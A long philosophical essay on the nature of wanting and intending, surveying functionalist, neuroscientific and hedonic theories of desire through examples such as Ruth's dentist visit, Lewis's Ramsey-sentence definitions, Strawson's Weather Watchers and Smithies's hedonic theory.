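# What It Is to Want and to Intend, and Which Agents Do

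## What it means to want and to intend

Wanting and intending are states of mind that people often cite to explain what somebody did. To want something to be the case is to be in favor of it, whether or not one likes the prospect. Philosophers mostly call this state "desire". To intend something is to be settled on doing it, now or later. Philosophers of mind and action dispute nearly everything beyond these rough definitions, including whether a want is fundamentally a push towards action or a way of seeing something as good, and whether an intention is a kind of want.

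Suppose Ruth has a cracked molar and a dentist's appointment on Thursday. She wants to skip the appointment because she hates the drill, but she also wants to keep her teeth and thinks she will lose one if she stays away, so she intends to go. If a friend asks whether she wants to go, she will say no. If the friend sees her putting on her coat and asks what she is doing, she may say that she wants to get to the dentist by ten. Both answers are honest because they use "want" in different senses, which Alvarez (2008) distinguishes in *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions*. In the weak sense, a person can want something that she finds unappealing or even repugnant, and this is how most people want to go to the dentist. The strong sense, perhaps the more common one, involves preference and pleasure, and contrasts with duty or necessity. Philosophers who claim that people act on their desires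 normally mean the weak sense, which covers whatever moves a person to act. A theory limited to the strong sense could not explain why Ruth goes to the dentist.

Wanting differs from liking, at least in ordinary use. Ruth weakly wants to sit in the dentist's chair, but she likes nothing about it. This example doesn't refute those who define desire in terms of pleasure, because they can reply that Ruth takes pleasure in the thought of healthy teeth. But it does show that any pleasure she takes need not be in what she sets out to do.

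Intending differs from both. Ruth's wants conflict, as most people's often do, but she could not sensibly intend both to go and to stay at home. She can also intend to do something other than what she most wants. Awake on Wednesday night and picturing the needle, she may want to skip the appointment more than she wants anything else, and still intend to go because she has not reconsidered her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) likewise says that an intention involves a commitment and is more than a predominant desire.

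The same entry distinguishes three forms of intention. On Monday, Ruth intends to go to the surgery on Thursday. On Thursday, she boards a bus with the intention of getting there. She also boards the bus intentionally, not by mistake. It seems unlikely that "intention" simply has three meanings, and much of the philosophy of intention is an attempt to explain what unites them.

### What wants and intentions are about

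"Desire" can refer to somebody's desiring or to the thing she desires. Alvarez gives an example of each. If I have an intense desire to see Everest, my desiring is intense, but if I have an unattainable desire to win an Olympic medal, the medal is what I cannot attain. The desiring is usually called the attitude, and what is desired is called the content. Ruth can take several attitudes to the same content. She can believe that her tooth will survive, doubt that it will, or want it to.

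Most theorists state the content of a want with a that-clause, though people ordinarily say they want tea or a new bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that someone who wants tea might want to possess a cup or to drink one, soon or eventually, and that there is normally a fact about which of these would satisfy her. The same seems to be true of an owl that wants a vole. Other theorists maintain that some desires are simply for objects, partly because animals appear to want things without grasping propositions.

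Philosophers usually distinguish wanting from believing by direction of fit. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while the world satisfies a want by coming to match it. If Ruth believes that the tooth is sound and an X-ray shows a crack, she ought to give up the belief. If she wants it to be sound, the crack gives her no reason to stop wanting that. Philosophers disagree about what the metaphor of fit means. Some take it to concern what ought to conform to what. Others take it to concern causes, in that the world tends to produce true beliefs and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, observe that the usual interpretation has motivation built into it, so that when the world doesn't match a desire, the person should act to make it match.

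That interpretation suits Ruth's want for a sound tooth better than it suits a want for fine weather on Saturday. People constantly want things they cannot bring about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives stranger examples: wanting never to have been born, wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does, even wanting pi to be a rational number. Those who identify desire with a disposition to act sometimes answer that these are mere wishes. That answer has a drawback, because Ruth's two wants have a good deal in common. Each has a content that the world may or may not come to match, and each can leave her relieved or disappointed.

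Her attitude to the weather cannot be an intention. She can intend to hang out the washing if Saturday is fine, but she cannot intend Saturday to be fine. The objects of intention seem to be things to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "I intend that p" can be turned into "I intend to bring it about that p", but translating in the other direction works badly, since "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I do not mind whether I walk or somebody carries me. Michael Thompson and others who follow Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern debate, explain this by holding that to intend something is already to be under way with doing it, so what one intends is an action. Those who think of intention as a mental state can say instead that an intention guides what it represents, so it can only represent something that can be guided. Wayne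 Davis and Luca Ferrero reject the restriction and take intending *that* something be so as basic. Campbell, in *Propositionalism about intention*, replies that philosophers typically accept that view by default and owe an argument for it. Both sides can agree that she cannot intend fine weather, because even if the content of an intention is a proposition, a person who regards the weather as beyond her influence cannot be settled on bringing it about.

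A want can also be *standing*, meaning that a person has it even when she isn't thinking about it, or *occurrent*, meaning that it is present in her thought. Ruth wants to keep her teeth even while she is asleep. Some philosophers say that only occurrent desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is a mere disposition to have them. But standing desires seem to explain things. If the word "enamel" in a magazine caught Ruth's eye while she was thinking about lunch, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to keep her teeth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a desire as occurrent if it is playing a role in the mind at the moment, even if the person doesn't notice it. On this definition, someone who clumsily breaks an inkstand because he unknowingly wants a new one has an occurrent desire. Intentions can be standing too. Ruth still intends to go on Thursday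 when she is thinking about something else.

A want is *intrinsic* if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and *instrumental* if she wants it only as a means. One can tell them apart by asking what would happen if a belief changed. If the dentist called to say that he couldn't save Ruth's tooth or do anything else for her, she would immediately stop wanting to keep the appointment, while her want to keep the tooth would turn into regret. Many wants are mixed. For example, a father may want his daughter to do well both for her own sake and because he would lose sleep if she did badly. The weak sense of "want" applies most naturally to means, since a person can want a means for the sake of something else without enjoying anything about it.

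### From Aristotle to pro-attitudes

The question of what wanting is began as a question about how animals move. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle asks what in the soul starts an animal moving from place to place. He rules out the power of nutrition because plants have it and stay where they are, and perception because many animals perceive but remain fixed to one spot all their lives. Thought alone is not enough, since a person can know medicine without healing anybody, and a weak-willed person can think she should do one thing but follow her desire to do another. Appetite does not fully account for movement either, since people who resist temptation have the appetite and do not act on it. Aristotle concludes that appetite and practical thought both play a part, but appetite plays the larger one, because it can produce movement against calculation, while thought never produces movement without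 appetite. The process starts with the object of appetite, the thing wanted, which must be something that action can bring about. This excludes Ruth's fine Saturday. He treated deliberate choice separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium*, his account of movement was meant to cover everything from rational human agents to the humblest insects.

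Thomas Hobbes took the connection with movement literally. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he held that small motions inside the body, which he called "endeavour", precede every visible step or blow. Endeavour towards something is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from it is aversion. To deliberate is to have alternating appetites and aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing, and the will is the last of these before the act. Hobbes accepted that beasts therefore deliberate and will too. He also accepted that Ruth's resolve on Monday would be only an inclination, since no action depends on it once a later appetite takes over. This is hard to square with the way people rely on their intentions from one day to the next. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739), argued that reason discovers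 causes and effects, but that these discoveries leave a person unmoved unless she already cares about the cause or the effect. Reason alone can therefore never move the will. Nor can it hold back a passion, because that would take a contrary impulse, which reason cannot produce. He thought people believe otherwise because they mistake calm desires for reason, since such desires are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". Ruth's concern for her teeth is probably a desire of this kind. Hume's remark matters for what came afterwards, because wants that are hardly felt have to be identified in some other way, most obviously by their effects.

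The modern debate goes back to Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens by asking how a reason is related to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's reason for doing it (Hieronymi, *Reasons for Action*, 2011). Davidson answered that the agent has a "pro-attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Ruth, for example, is in favour of doing what will save her teeth, and she believes that catching this bus will help. "Pro-attitude" is a deliberate catch-all. Philosophers have applied it to cravings for gin, a preference for mangoes over peaches, the goal of conquering the world and the wish never to have been born, and they still dispute whether these are one kind of state or many. Davidson could use the term to explain actions without settling that dispute.

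Davidson's first theory also did not treat intentions as states of mind. He thought that stating Ruth's intention in boarding the bus only redescribes her action in terms of her pro-attitude and belief. But on Monday Ruth already intends to go, though she has not yet taken any step toward going. By 1978 Davidson had recognized that his theory left out such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most later work has followed him in treating intention for the future as a distinct state of mind.

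### Goal-directed systems and the two questions

Aristotle's question about animals can also be asked about anything else that behaves as though it were after something. As a first definition, a goal-directed system is one that varies its behaviour with circumstances so as to bring about a certain outcome. A thermostat with its heater is one, because it keeps the room at about twenty degrees whether the cold comes from an open window or a frosty night. A rat that finds a new way to the food when an experimenter blocks the old one is another. So is a language-model agent (a language model running in a loop with tools to carry out tasks) if it tries a second repair when its first fails to fix a program.

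The definition excludes mere tendencies. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she does not adjust what she does to make sure she stutters, and nobody would say that she therefore wants to. The definition does not, however, require an agent to be *for* the outcome. The philosopher Warren Quinn, in an example that Lauria and Deonna retell, describes a person disposed to switch on every radio she comes across. She does not enjoy it, she does not do it to hear music, and she sees no good in it. If we add that she will cross a room to reach a radio and hunt for the plug when the set is dead, her behaviour is clearly goal-directed. Quinn's intuition was that she does not want to turn on radios. Someone who thinks wants are dispositions to act will say that she does, and that it is a peculiar thing to want. I doubt that the example alone can settle this, but it shows that two people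 could agree on every fact about her behaviour and still disagree about whether she wants anything.

Bringing in the agent's beliefs does not obviously help. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way, even though he very much wants to avoid a double fault. People also have wants they do not act on. A patient who is fasting before an operation wants to eat but takes no step towards food. Alvarez uses this example to show that people do not adopt everything they want as a goal. An observer who watched Ruth walk into the surgery on Thursday would have no evidence that she also wanted to be somewhere else.

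We therefore have to look at what lies behind the behaviour. In *Wanting and Intending*, Roughley (2015) asks two questions: what is it to want, and what is it to intend? The first asks what makes Ruth's state on Wednesday night a want to skip the dentist, rather than a belief about dentists or a bout of nerves. The second asks what must be added to her wants before she intends to go. Putting it this way favours the view that intentions are built from wants. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends a view of this kind, on which an intention is just a desire paired with the right belief. Thompson, who holds that Ruth is already on her way to the dentist on Monday, would not begin from a want at all. Many philosophers fall between the two. They think that intending to go takes something more than wanting and believing, but disagree about what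 it is.

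## Wanting as a functional role

Hume thought that people know their calm desires mainly by their effects. Functionalists make the stronger claim that a state is a want *because* of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. On this view, Ruth's state on Wednesday night is a want to skip the dentist because it tends to make her reach for the phone to cancel, and would leave her relieved if the surgery rang to say it was closed. It is hard to describe such a role without using "want" or other mental words that need defining just as badly, but the philosopher David Lewis found a way to do it.

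### Building the definition

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, starts from a country-house murder. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The names are new to the audience and the detective doesn't define them, but the audience understands them because each name stands for whoever did what the story attributes to it. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this, and no other three people did, then X is Plum. This follows from the story and the facts, without any further hypothesis. The detective could have dropped the names and begun, "There are three people such that the first of them..." Logicians call this version the Ramsey sentence of the story.

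Lewis proposed to treat everyday psychology as a story of this kind. The first step is to collect the platitudes about mental states, the things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A very short list for wanting tea might run:

1. If someone wants tea and believes that filling the kettle will get her some, she tends to fill the kettle, unless she wants something else more.
2. If someone wants tea and comes to believe that she is about to get it, she tends to be pleased.
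3. If someone has gone for hours without a drink, she tends to want one.
4. If a cup of tea stands in front of someone in good light and her eyes are open, she tends to believe that it is there.

The second step is to join these into one long sentence and put a variable in place of each mental term: *x* for wanting, *y* for believing and *z* for being pleased. The first platitude becomes "If someone has *x* towards her having tea, and *y* towards the proposition that filling the kettle will get her some, she tends to fill the kettle, unless she has *x* more strongly towards something else." Words like "kettle" stay as they are, because people understood them already. If T[x, y, z] stands for the whole sentence, its Ramsey sentence is

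∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

which means that some three states are related to one another, to kettles and to hours without a drink in the ways the platitudes describe. The last step is the definition:

⟨wanting, believing, being pleased⟩ = the ⟨x, y, z⟩ such that T[x, y, z].

Wanting is the first member of the only trio of states that fits the platitudes. The right-hand side of this definition contains no mental words. Wanting tea doesn't need a separate definition. Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, and wanting can be treated the same way. The full platitudes then cover any proposition *p*, and Ruth's having tea is one case.

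Some platitudes may be false, so Lewis required the states to satisfy only most of them. He accepted that if nothing came close to satisfying them, there would be no wants. He expected physiologists to discover what fills the role in humans, presumably some state of the brain, and he allowed that a different state might fill it in another species.

The definition of wanting has to mention belief because no behaviour is typical of wanting tea on its own. If Ruth wants tea but believes that her kettle is broken, she may knock on her neighbour's door. If she believes that the milkman has poisoned the tea caddy, she will leave it alone. The belief that filling the kettle will produce tea has no typical behaviour either, since someone who hates tea can hold it and sit still. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* quotes a definition from Robert Stalnaker that allows for this. He says that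 a person desires something if she is disposed to do what would tend to make it happen, supposing that her beliefs were true. By this definition, Ruth still wants tea if she spoons gravy powder into the pot believing that it is tea. But the definition takes belief for granted, so it would be circular to then define belief by what it leads people to do, given their desires. Lewis avoids the circle by treating belief and desire as two unknowns and solving for them together, as one can with a pair of equations when neither is enough alone.

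### One effect or many

Functionalists disagree about which platitudes matter. D. M. Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) takes a mental state to be primarily a "state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Its causes matter only secondarily, and only in some cases. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes this as granting quite a lot to behaviourism while insisting that mental states are inner causes, which science can then identify with states of the nervous system. On this account, the only effect that counts for wanting is action towards the thing wanted.

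Michael Smith's account also defines desire by action, but it includes belief from the start. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Smith used the same idea to replace the metaphor of direction of fit, arguing that the difference it describes between beliefs and desires is only a difference in dispositions. When the X-ray shows a crack, Ruth's belief that her tooth is sound tends to disappear, while her desire for it to be sound tends to persist and lead her to see the dentist.

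Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends the view that beliefs and desires explain action, but doubts that the contrast is so simple. Some desires fade when their object is absent, as Hume noticed about affection for people who have gone away. Others last while their object is present. A woman in a warm bath wants to be in it, perceives that she is, and is disposed to stay. Smith's formula does not describe her, because it covers only what a want does when its object is missing. How a desire responds to evidence therefore seems to depend on what it is a desire for. This is especially awkward for Smith, who is also a functionalist about content. On his view, a state's behaviour is supposed to settle what it is about, so he cannot settle what it is about first and then work out how a desire with that content ought to behave.

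The strength of wants is also a problem for single-effect accounts. If a want is a disposition to act, a stronger want should be a stronger disposition. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person is more disposed to help a child she loves when she is cheerful than when she is low, and when she is awake than when she is half asleep. It would be odd to conclude that she cares less about the child's welfare when she is low or sleepy. It seems better to say that her want stays the same while its effect on her actions varies, but this is hard to say if the want is just the disposition to act.

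A longer list of effects avoids this, because a strong want can then have one or two weak effects. Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim proposed such an account in 1963, before Armstrong or Lewis published theirs, and Robert Audi offered another in 1973. Brandt and Kim called wanting a "theoretical construct". Francisco (1974), in *Wants and Acts*, explains that they meant the word gets its meaning from a common-sense scheme of explanation. The scheme consists partly of conditional statements, such as "if a person enjoys daydreaming about something, they want it". Explaining an action by a want places the action in a wider pattern of regularities. William Alston makes similar statements about wanting, which Francisco also discusses. If a person wants something, the thought of it will be pleasant, things associated with it are likely to bring it to mind, and related objects are more likely than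 others to catch the person's eye.

Francisco objects that no statement of this sort is a logically necessary or sufficient condition of wanting. For example, people sometimes want to do something because it is right, yet find the thought of it unpleasant. This is a good objection to treating a single statement as a definition, but it does not affect Lewis, who asks only that most of the platitudes hold. It also supports using a longer list. Someone whose nerves make him serve a double fault is disposed to do it, but he takes no pleasure in the prospect and is not alert to opportunities to do it, so a functionalist with a long list can deny that he wants to. The functionalist can say the same of Warren Quinn's man with the radios.

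### A role that science discovers

All these accounts draw the role from what ordinary people already know, whereas Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), drew it from neuroscience. He argued that the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of action, pleasure and some of the pull that wanted things have on thought and attention. The system's output drives a kind of unconscious learning that strengthens whatever tendencies led up to a reward. Schroeder concluded that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning.

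When Ruth's brain represents that she is drinking tea, her reward system responds with a signal that makes her slightly more likely to repeat, next time, the actions that led to the tea. On Schroeder's theory, she wants tea because a representation of her having tea plays this role. Wanting tea ordinarily leads her to go to the kettle and to enjoy the first sip, but she could want tea without doing either.

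Carolyn Morillo had identified activity in the same reward system with pleasure, so that episodes of pleasure would be desires. Activity in the system coincides with pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure. This fits Morillo's view, but it also fits Schroeder's view that the activity is one cause of pleasure among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some drugs give pleasure without working through the reward system, and that rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes. This evidence favors Schroeder's view of pleasure over Morillo's, but it does not yet show that learning, rather than some other effect of the system, makes a state a desire.

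One strange consequence of Schroeder's theory is that a creature that could neither move nor feel might want sunny days, provided that it could represent them and learn in the right way. It would never do anything to get one and would feel nothing when one came. Critics object that nobody acquires the idea of wanting by hearing about reward signals, and that the ordinary idea is entirely about action and feeling. Schroeder can answer that nobody acquires the idea of water by hearing about hydrogen either. If desire is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not people have noticed what unites it, the features by which people recognise desire may not be essential to it.

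Functionalism is the name of two different projects. Conceptual functionalists claim to state what the word "want" means, and so what anyone who understands the word already grasps, at least implicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* calls this position analytic functionalism and traces it to Lewis's theory. Empirical functionalists, among whom the philosopher Ned Block counted Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, offer functional descriptions as hypotheses for science to test. Schroeder's theory is of this second sort. An imaginary creature that clearly wanted something without filling the proposed role would refute a conceptual functionalist, because it would show that the meaning of "want" allows such a case. It would not refute an empirical functionalist, just as a story about water that isn't H₂O would not refute a chemist.

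### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson described creatures of just this kind in *Mental Reality* (1994). The Weather Watchers are sentient and intelligent, with beliefs and emotions. They live rooted to the ground and take a profound interest in the local weather, and they have no capacity whatever for action. His argument against treating desire as a disposition to act can be set out in four premises:

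1. There could be creatures like the Weather Watchers.
2. They could want the sun to come out.
3. They would not be disposed to do anything to bring this about.
4. If wanting something were being disposed to act so as to bring it about, nobody could want it without being so disposed.

It follows that wanting is not a disposition to act. The fourth premise only states the disputed definition, so a defender of that definition has to reject one of the other premises. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's edited volume, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that desires are dispositions to act. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a commentary on that chapter, describes Strawson's story as a counterexample that seems to have particularly bothered them.

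The third premise is the most natural one to challenge. A sugar lump that never gets wet is still soluble. Perhaps a Weather Watcher likewise has a disposition to act that it never manifests, because if it had limbs and believed that waving them would part the clouds, it would wave them. A paralysed person keeps her dispositions to act, and her frustration comes partly from having them. Strawson answered that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007) defends this restriction with an example. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too if someone first organised it into Milligan, but nobody thinks the heap is disposed to applaud now.

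A Weather Watcher is less like the heap than Strawson's answer suggests, since it already has the beliefs and the interest in sunshine. But it would need more than limbs to be disposed to wave. Something would also have to connect its state to the limbs, and one could connect them in many ways, including one that made it shut its eyes whenever it wanted sun. The disposition to wave seems to come from that connection, unless the creature's mind already settles which movements would follow, in which case it seems to have had the disposition all along. Strawson needs the mind to leave this open, and nothing in the idea of a creature that has never acted rules that out.

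Milligan also looks for wants without dispositions among human beings. Mr X has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. His friend Mr Y has no interest in planets, but he wants X to be right, and once he understands the paper he wants Torter to be H₂O. The friendship gives this want what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness". Yet Y may never be disposed to do anything about Torter, even to gaze wistfully at the sky. But Y is already an agent, so Strawson's restriction doesn't rule out the functionalist's reply that Y would act if he believed that some action of his would make the theory true. Milligan looks for a further restriction, but he concedes that one cannot exclude every change in what an agent believes, since he himself is disposed to applaud at the opera but does so only when he comes to believe that it is over. The Weather Watchers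 are therefore the harder case for functionalists, although they are less familiar than people with helpless wants.

Another reply accepts Strawson's premises about individuals but defines wanting by what is typical of a kind. Lewis (1983), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (first published in 1966), characterises an experience by its "syndrome of most typical causes and effects", and what is typical need not happen every time. A paralysed man can want to scratch his nose because he is in the state that typically makes people scratch. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau similarly hold that desires have the *function* of producing action even when they fail to, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. This reply explains how injured people can still want things, but it has trouble with the Weather Watchers, because Strawson made them a whole race. No action is typical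 of them, and none of their ancestors ever got more sunshine by wanting it. A functionalist could still place them in a wider kind that includes human beings, perhaps because the same sort of brain state underlies an interest in the sun in both, but nothing in Strawson's story requires that.

Functionalists who list more effects of wanting can answer the argument more easily. The Weather Watchers can be glad when the sun comes out, be disappointed when it doesn't, and attend to every break in the cloud. If wanting requires only most of its typical effects, they may qualify without the effects on action. In that case the argument refutes the accounts of Armstrong and Smith, but not that of Brandt and Kim, and perhaps not that of Lewis. These functionalists must then deny that the link with action is one of the platitudes that every want has to satisfy. Donald Davidson and others cannot give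 this reply, because they take wants to be states that the best interpretation of a creature's behaviour would assign to it, and the Weather Watchers have no behaviour to interpret.

The remaining option is to challenge the second premise by saying that the Weather Watchers have mere wishes about the sun, but then Ruth's want for a fine Saturday is a mere wish too. A theory that reclassifies so much of what people ordinarily call wanting needs a reason for doing so other than avoiding a counterexample.

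### Symptoms and the first-person view

In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but he thinks the longer lists are mistaken too. He accepts the items on them and gives one of the fullest lists himself, which Ruth's interest in Saturday's weather illustrates. In other cases, the most prominent effect of wanting something is acting to bring it about, but Ruth cannot make the weather fine. She does act to find out whether it will be, by checking the forecast, and she talks about it to her neighbour. She notices news about the weather, and even an advertisement for sunglasses, merely associated with sunshine. She would also notice anything that could help bring about fine weather, if such a thing existed. She imagines the washing on the line, sometimes without meaning to. Her wanting also affects her feelings; for example, she is pleased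 if the sun comes out.

In *Wanting and Its Symptoms*, a chapter of *Wanting and Intending*, Roughley calls this collection "the optative syndrome". He argues that functionalists mistake the symptoms of wanting for wanting itself. To show that the symptoms are inessential, he extends Strawson's story by imagining that the Weather Watchers also lose the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. These Disaffected Weather Watchers still set standards for the weather and note inwardly whether it meets them, but they get no satisfaction when it does. Roughley thinks the core of wanting survives, although he admits that people might not call it "wanting" in the everyday sense.

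The creatures in his example still note whether the weather has met their standard, and the standard and a belief about the weather together cause them to do so. Roughley insists that they must keep the capacity to believe, because nobody can have the attitude that something is to be the case without a conception of things being the case. A functionalist might say that the standard therefore still has a small functional role, and that one that never affected what its owner noticed or thought would be hard to distinguish from no standard. Roughley would reply that this shows only that such a standard would be hard to detect. He agrees with Nick Zangwill that the essence of a mental state "explains its causal powers; it is not constituted by them".

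Lewis can accept some of that. Doctors who first define measles as whatever causes a certain rash and fever, and later find the virus, have not confused the disease with the rash. Lewis likewise identifies a want with the state that fills the role, and that state does explain Ruth's trip to the kettle. But he holds that people can say which state they mean by "wanting" only by describing its causes and effects. Roughley's deeper disagreement is with this claim, because he thinks people understand wanting first of all from the position of the one who wants.

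Part of his complaint concerns how people know what they want. Ruth can usually say that she wants tea without watching to see whether she heads for the kettle. Alvin Goldman made the same objection to purely dispositional accounts, which seem to imply that people must infer their wants from their own behaviour. Roughley compares Armstrong with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who suggested that saying "I was on the point of going home" might be equivalent to reporting that one had observed in oneself the events that usually precede going home. On both views, a person seems to be an observer who detects her own wants.

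Lewis's method can account for Ruth's knowledge of what she wants. He considered adding platitudes about the reliability of introspection, and giving them so much weight that no two states could count as pain and the belief that one is in pain if the belief ever occurred without the pain. He neither endorsed nor rejected this. A functionalist about wanting could add a weaker platitude, that people who want something usually believe without inference that they do. Ruth would then generally know what she wants because of what wanting is, not by luck.

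But Roughley also calls the core of wanting "irreducibly practical". When somebody asks Ruth what she wants to drink, she normally thinks about tea and coffee and comes to favour one, rather than looking for a state inside herself and reporting it. Adding a platitude about reliable self-knowledge doesn't capture this, since a perfectly reliable detector would also satisfy it. The functionalist's best answer is probably that "I'd like tea" may express Ruth's state without describing it, and that this state can still be the one that fills the role. A definition of wanting can be correct even if people don't consult it when deciding what to drink.

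## Wanting as a relation to pleasure

Strawson invented the Weather Watchers to show that wanting is not a disposition to act. He proposed that wanting something is linked first of all to being pleased if it comes about and unhappy if it does not. This is a hedonistic theory of desire, or close to one. Such theories treat feeling, which functionalists list as one of many effects of desire, as what all wants have in common. They don't imply that people want only pleasure. On a hedonistic theory, a mother can want her son to recover for his own sake, though her wanting it consists in some relation between his recovery and her feelings.

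### Unease, expectation and imagination

In John Locke's version, set out in his *Essay*, to want something is to feel uneasy at its absence. This fits hunger and thirst, but Roughley gives the example of a woman deciding what to do on the first morning of her holiday. She pictures a swim or a trip to the castle and sees which appeals to her, rather than searching herself for unease.

A follower of Locke might answer that once she pictures the swim, she is uneasy at not being in the water. Perhaps she is, but then she is uneasy because she wants to swim. Roughley calls such discomfort the "pain of exclusion", and he tests for it by asking whether the discomfort would go away if the want did. A child who is miserable about a toy in a shop window would feel better if he got the toy, but he would feel just as much better if he forgot about it. His misery results from wanting the toy, so the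 want can't consist in the misery. A dry mouth is different, because it would still be unpleasant if Ruth stopped wanting water.

On one reading of Hume, to want something is to believe that it would bring one pleasure. This fits the holidaymaker better, but it fails for wants about what happens after one's death. A father can want his children to do well when he is gone, though he doesn't expect to be there to enjoy it. It also fails for things wanted as means. Roughley's example is Jock, who takes cold showers and jogs before breakfast because he thinks they will make him healthy. He expects to enjoy being healthy, but not the showers. He might grow to like them, but he might also keep taking them for years and hate them throughout.

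Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, explained motivation by the pleasure people take in imagining things. He observed that a man can be drawn to a heroic death because the thought of it is pleasant, even though he expects the dying to be unpleasant. This view can also account for the father's want, since he can enjoy the thought of his children's future now. Schlick wasn't defining desire, but Roughley tests the idea as a definition and finds two kinds of counterexample. Someone may want to go to a concert because a friend has promised that she will enjoy it, but know so little about the music that she doesn't imagine it. People also enjoy imagining things they don't want, including things that would horrify them if they really happened.

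The concert is less of a problem if a want can be a *disposition* to feel pleasure. Hedonists need to allow this anyway, because Ruth still wants to keep her teeth when she is asleep and imagining nothing. Strawson's proposal can be restated as the view that to want something is to be disposed to be pleased on coming to believe that it is so. Christoph Fehige's 2001 version replaces believing with imagining. Roughley objects to both that a person can be disposed to enjoy foods she has never heard of without being at all moved to eat them. She will look for them only once she believes that she would enjoy them. If such dispositions were wants, people would act on beliefs about their wants and not on the wants themselves. Roughley's complaint against the functionalists, that people don't have to observe themselves to know what they want, applies here too.

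### Smithies's theory

The strongest current version of the view is Declan Smithies's. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies begins with a case that makes trouble for Strawson. Charlotte once saw a strange sport called bossaball on television, and she wants to watch it again. Part of the appeal is that she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. If she learned that she would, she would lose interest, and if she learned that she never would, she would lose interest then too. So she has no disposition to be pleased when she believes that her want will be satisfied, or displeased when she believes that it won't be. But she does enjoy imagining the game. Smithies therefore defines desire as follows:

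A person desires that *p* if and only if she takes pleasure in *p* when she imagines it, takes displeasure in not-*p* when she imagines that, or is disposed to do either.

An occurrent desire is the feeling itself, and a standing desire is the disposition to have it. The more pleasure a person is disposed to take in imagining something, the more she wants it. The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined. If a quirk of Ruth's brain gave her a pleasant tingle in the toes whenever she imagined rain, that would not mean she wanted rain. In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) builds on Smithies's work and explains the difference by saying that to take pleasure in something is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. The thing need not exist, so a person can take pleasure in having a flying car while daydreaming about one.

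Smithies argues that this definition fits even painful longing, which might seem to refute it. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena wants Demetrius to love her. Smithies says she is pained that he doesn't and takes pleasure in imagining that he does, which is why unrequited love is bittersweet. Pallies treats Romeo's pining in the same way.

Moving from belief to imagination may not solve the problem Charlotte raises for good. Smithies remarks that her case only has to be coherent to be a problem for Strawson. But a want that vanishes as soon as the person pictures it satisfied also seems coherent. Smithies could reply that this person has a disposition that disappears whenever something is about to trigger it. Philosophers call such dispositions "finkish" and have no objection to them in principle, but Strawson could have given the same reply about Charlotte.

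One of Smithies's three arguments for his theory concerns self-knowledge. Ruth has to ask or watch a friend to find out whether the friend wants another glass of wine, but she can find out whether she wants one herself just by thinking of having it and noticing how she feels. On Smithies's theory, Ruth doesn't have to infer what she wants, because the pleasant feeling *is* the occurrent desire. If desires were dispositions to act, the feeling would be at best evidence of a desire, and she would have to infer what she wants from it. Krista Lawlor accepts that people often do make such inferences, from what she calls "internal promptings".

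This is a good answer to Roughley's complaint about self-observation, at least for wants that a person is feeling. His objection about unfamiliar foods is harder to answer. Suppose someone describes a pear and blue cheese ice cream to Ruth, who has never thought of such a thing, and the idea delights her. It seems natural to say she now wants some. But she was already disposed to be delighted by the idea, so the theory appears to imply that she wanted it all along. Smithies could require that a person already be able to imagine what she desires. That would exclude Roughley's more exotic example of experiences possible only on Alpha Centauri, which no one has any concept of, but not the ice cream, because Ruth knows what pears and blue cheese are like.

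Smithies also argues from reasons for action. He assumes that every intrinsic desire gives a person some justifying reason to do what she has reason to think will satisfy it. If Ruth prefers the taste of gin to that of vodka, she has some reason to order gin, though she has a stronger reason not to if someone has mixed it with petrol. Quinn's man with the radios has no reason to turn them on, even when doing so has no drawbacks, so he doesn't intrinsically desire to. Smithies thinks the man lacks a desire because he takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on. Such pleasure would give him a reason, according to Smithies, because pleasure is a favourable response to its object and presents it as good. Quinn thought the man needed to believe that turning on radios was good in some way. Smithies thinks this requirement is too strong, since children and animals can have reasons to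 pursue what they want without judging that it is good.

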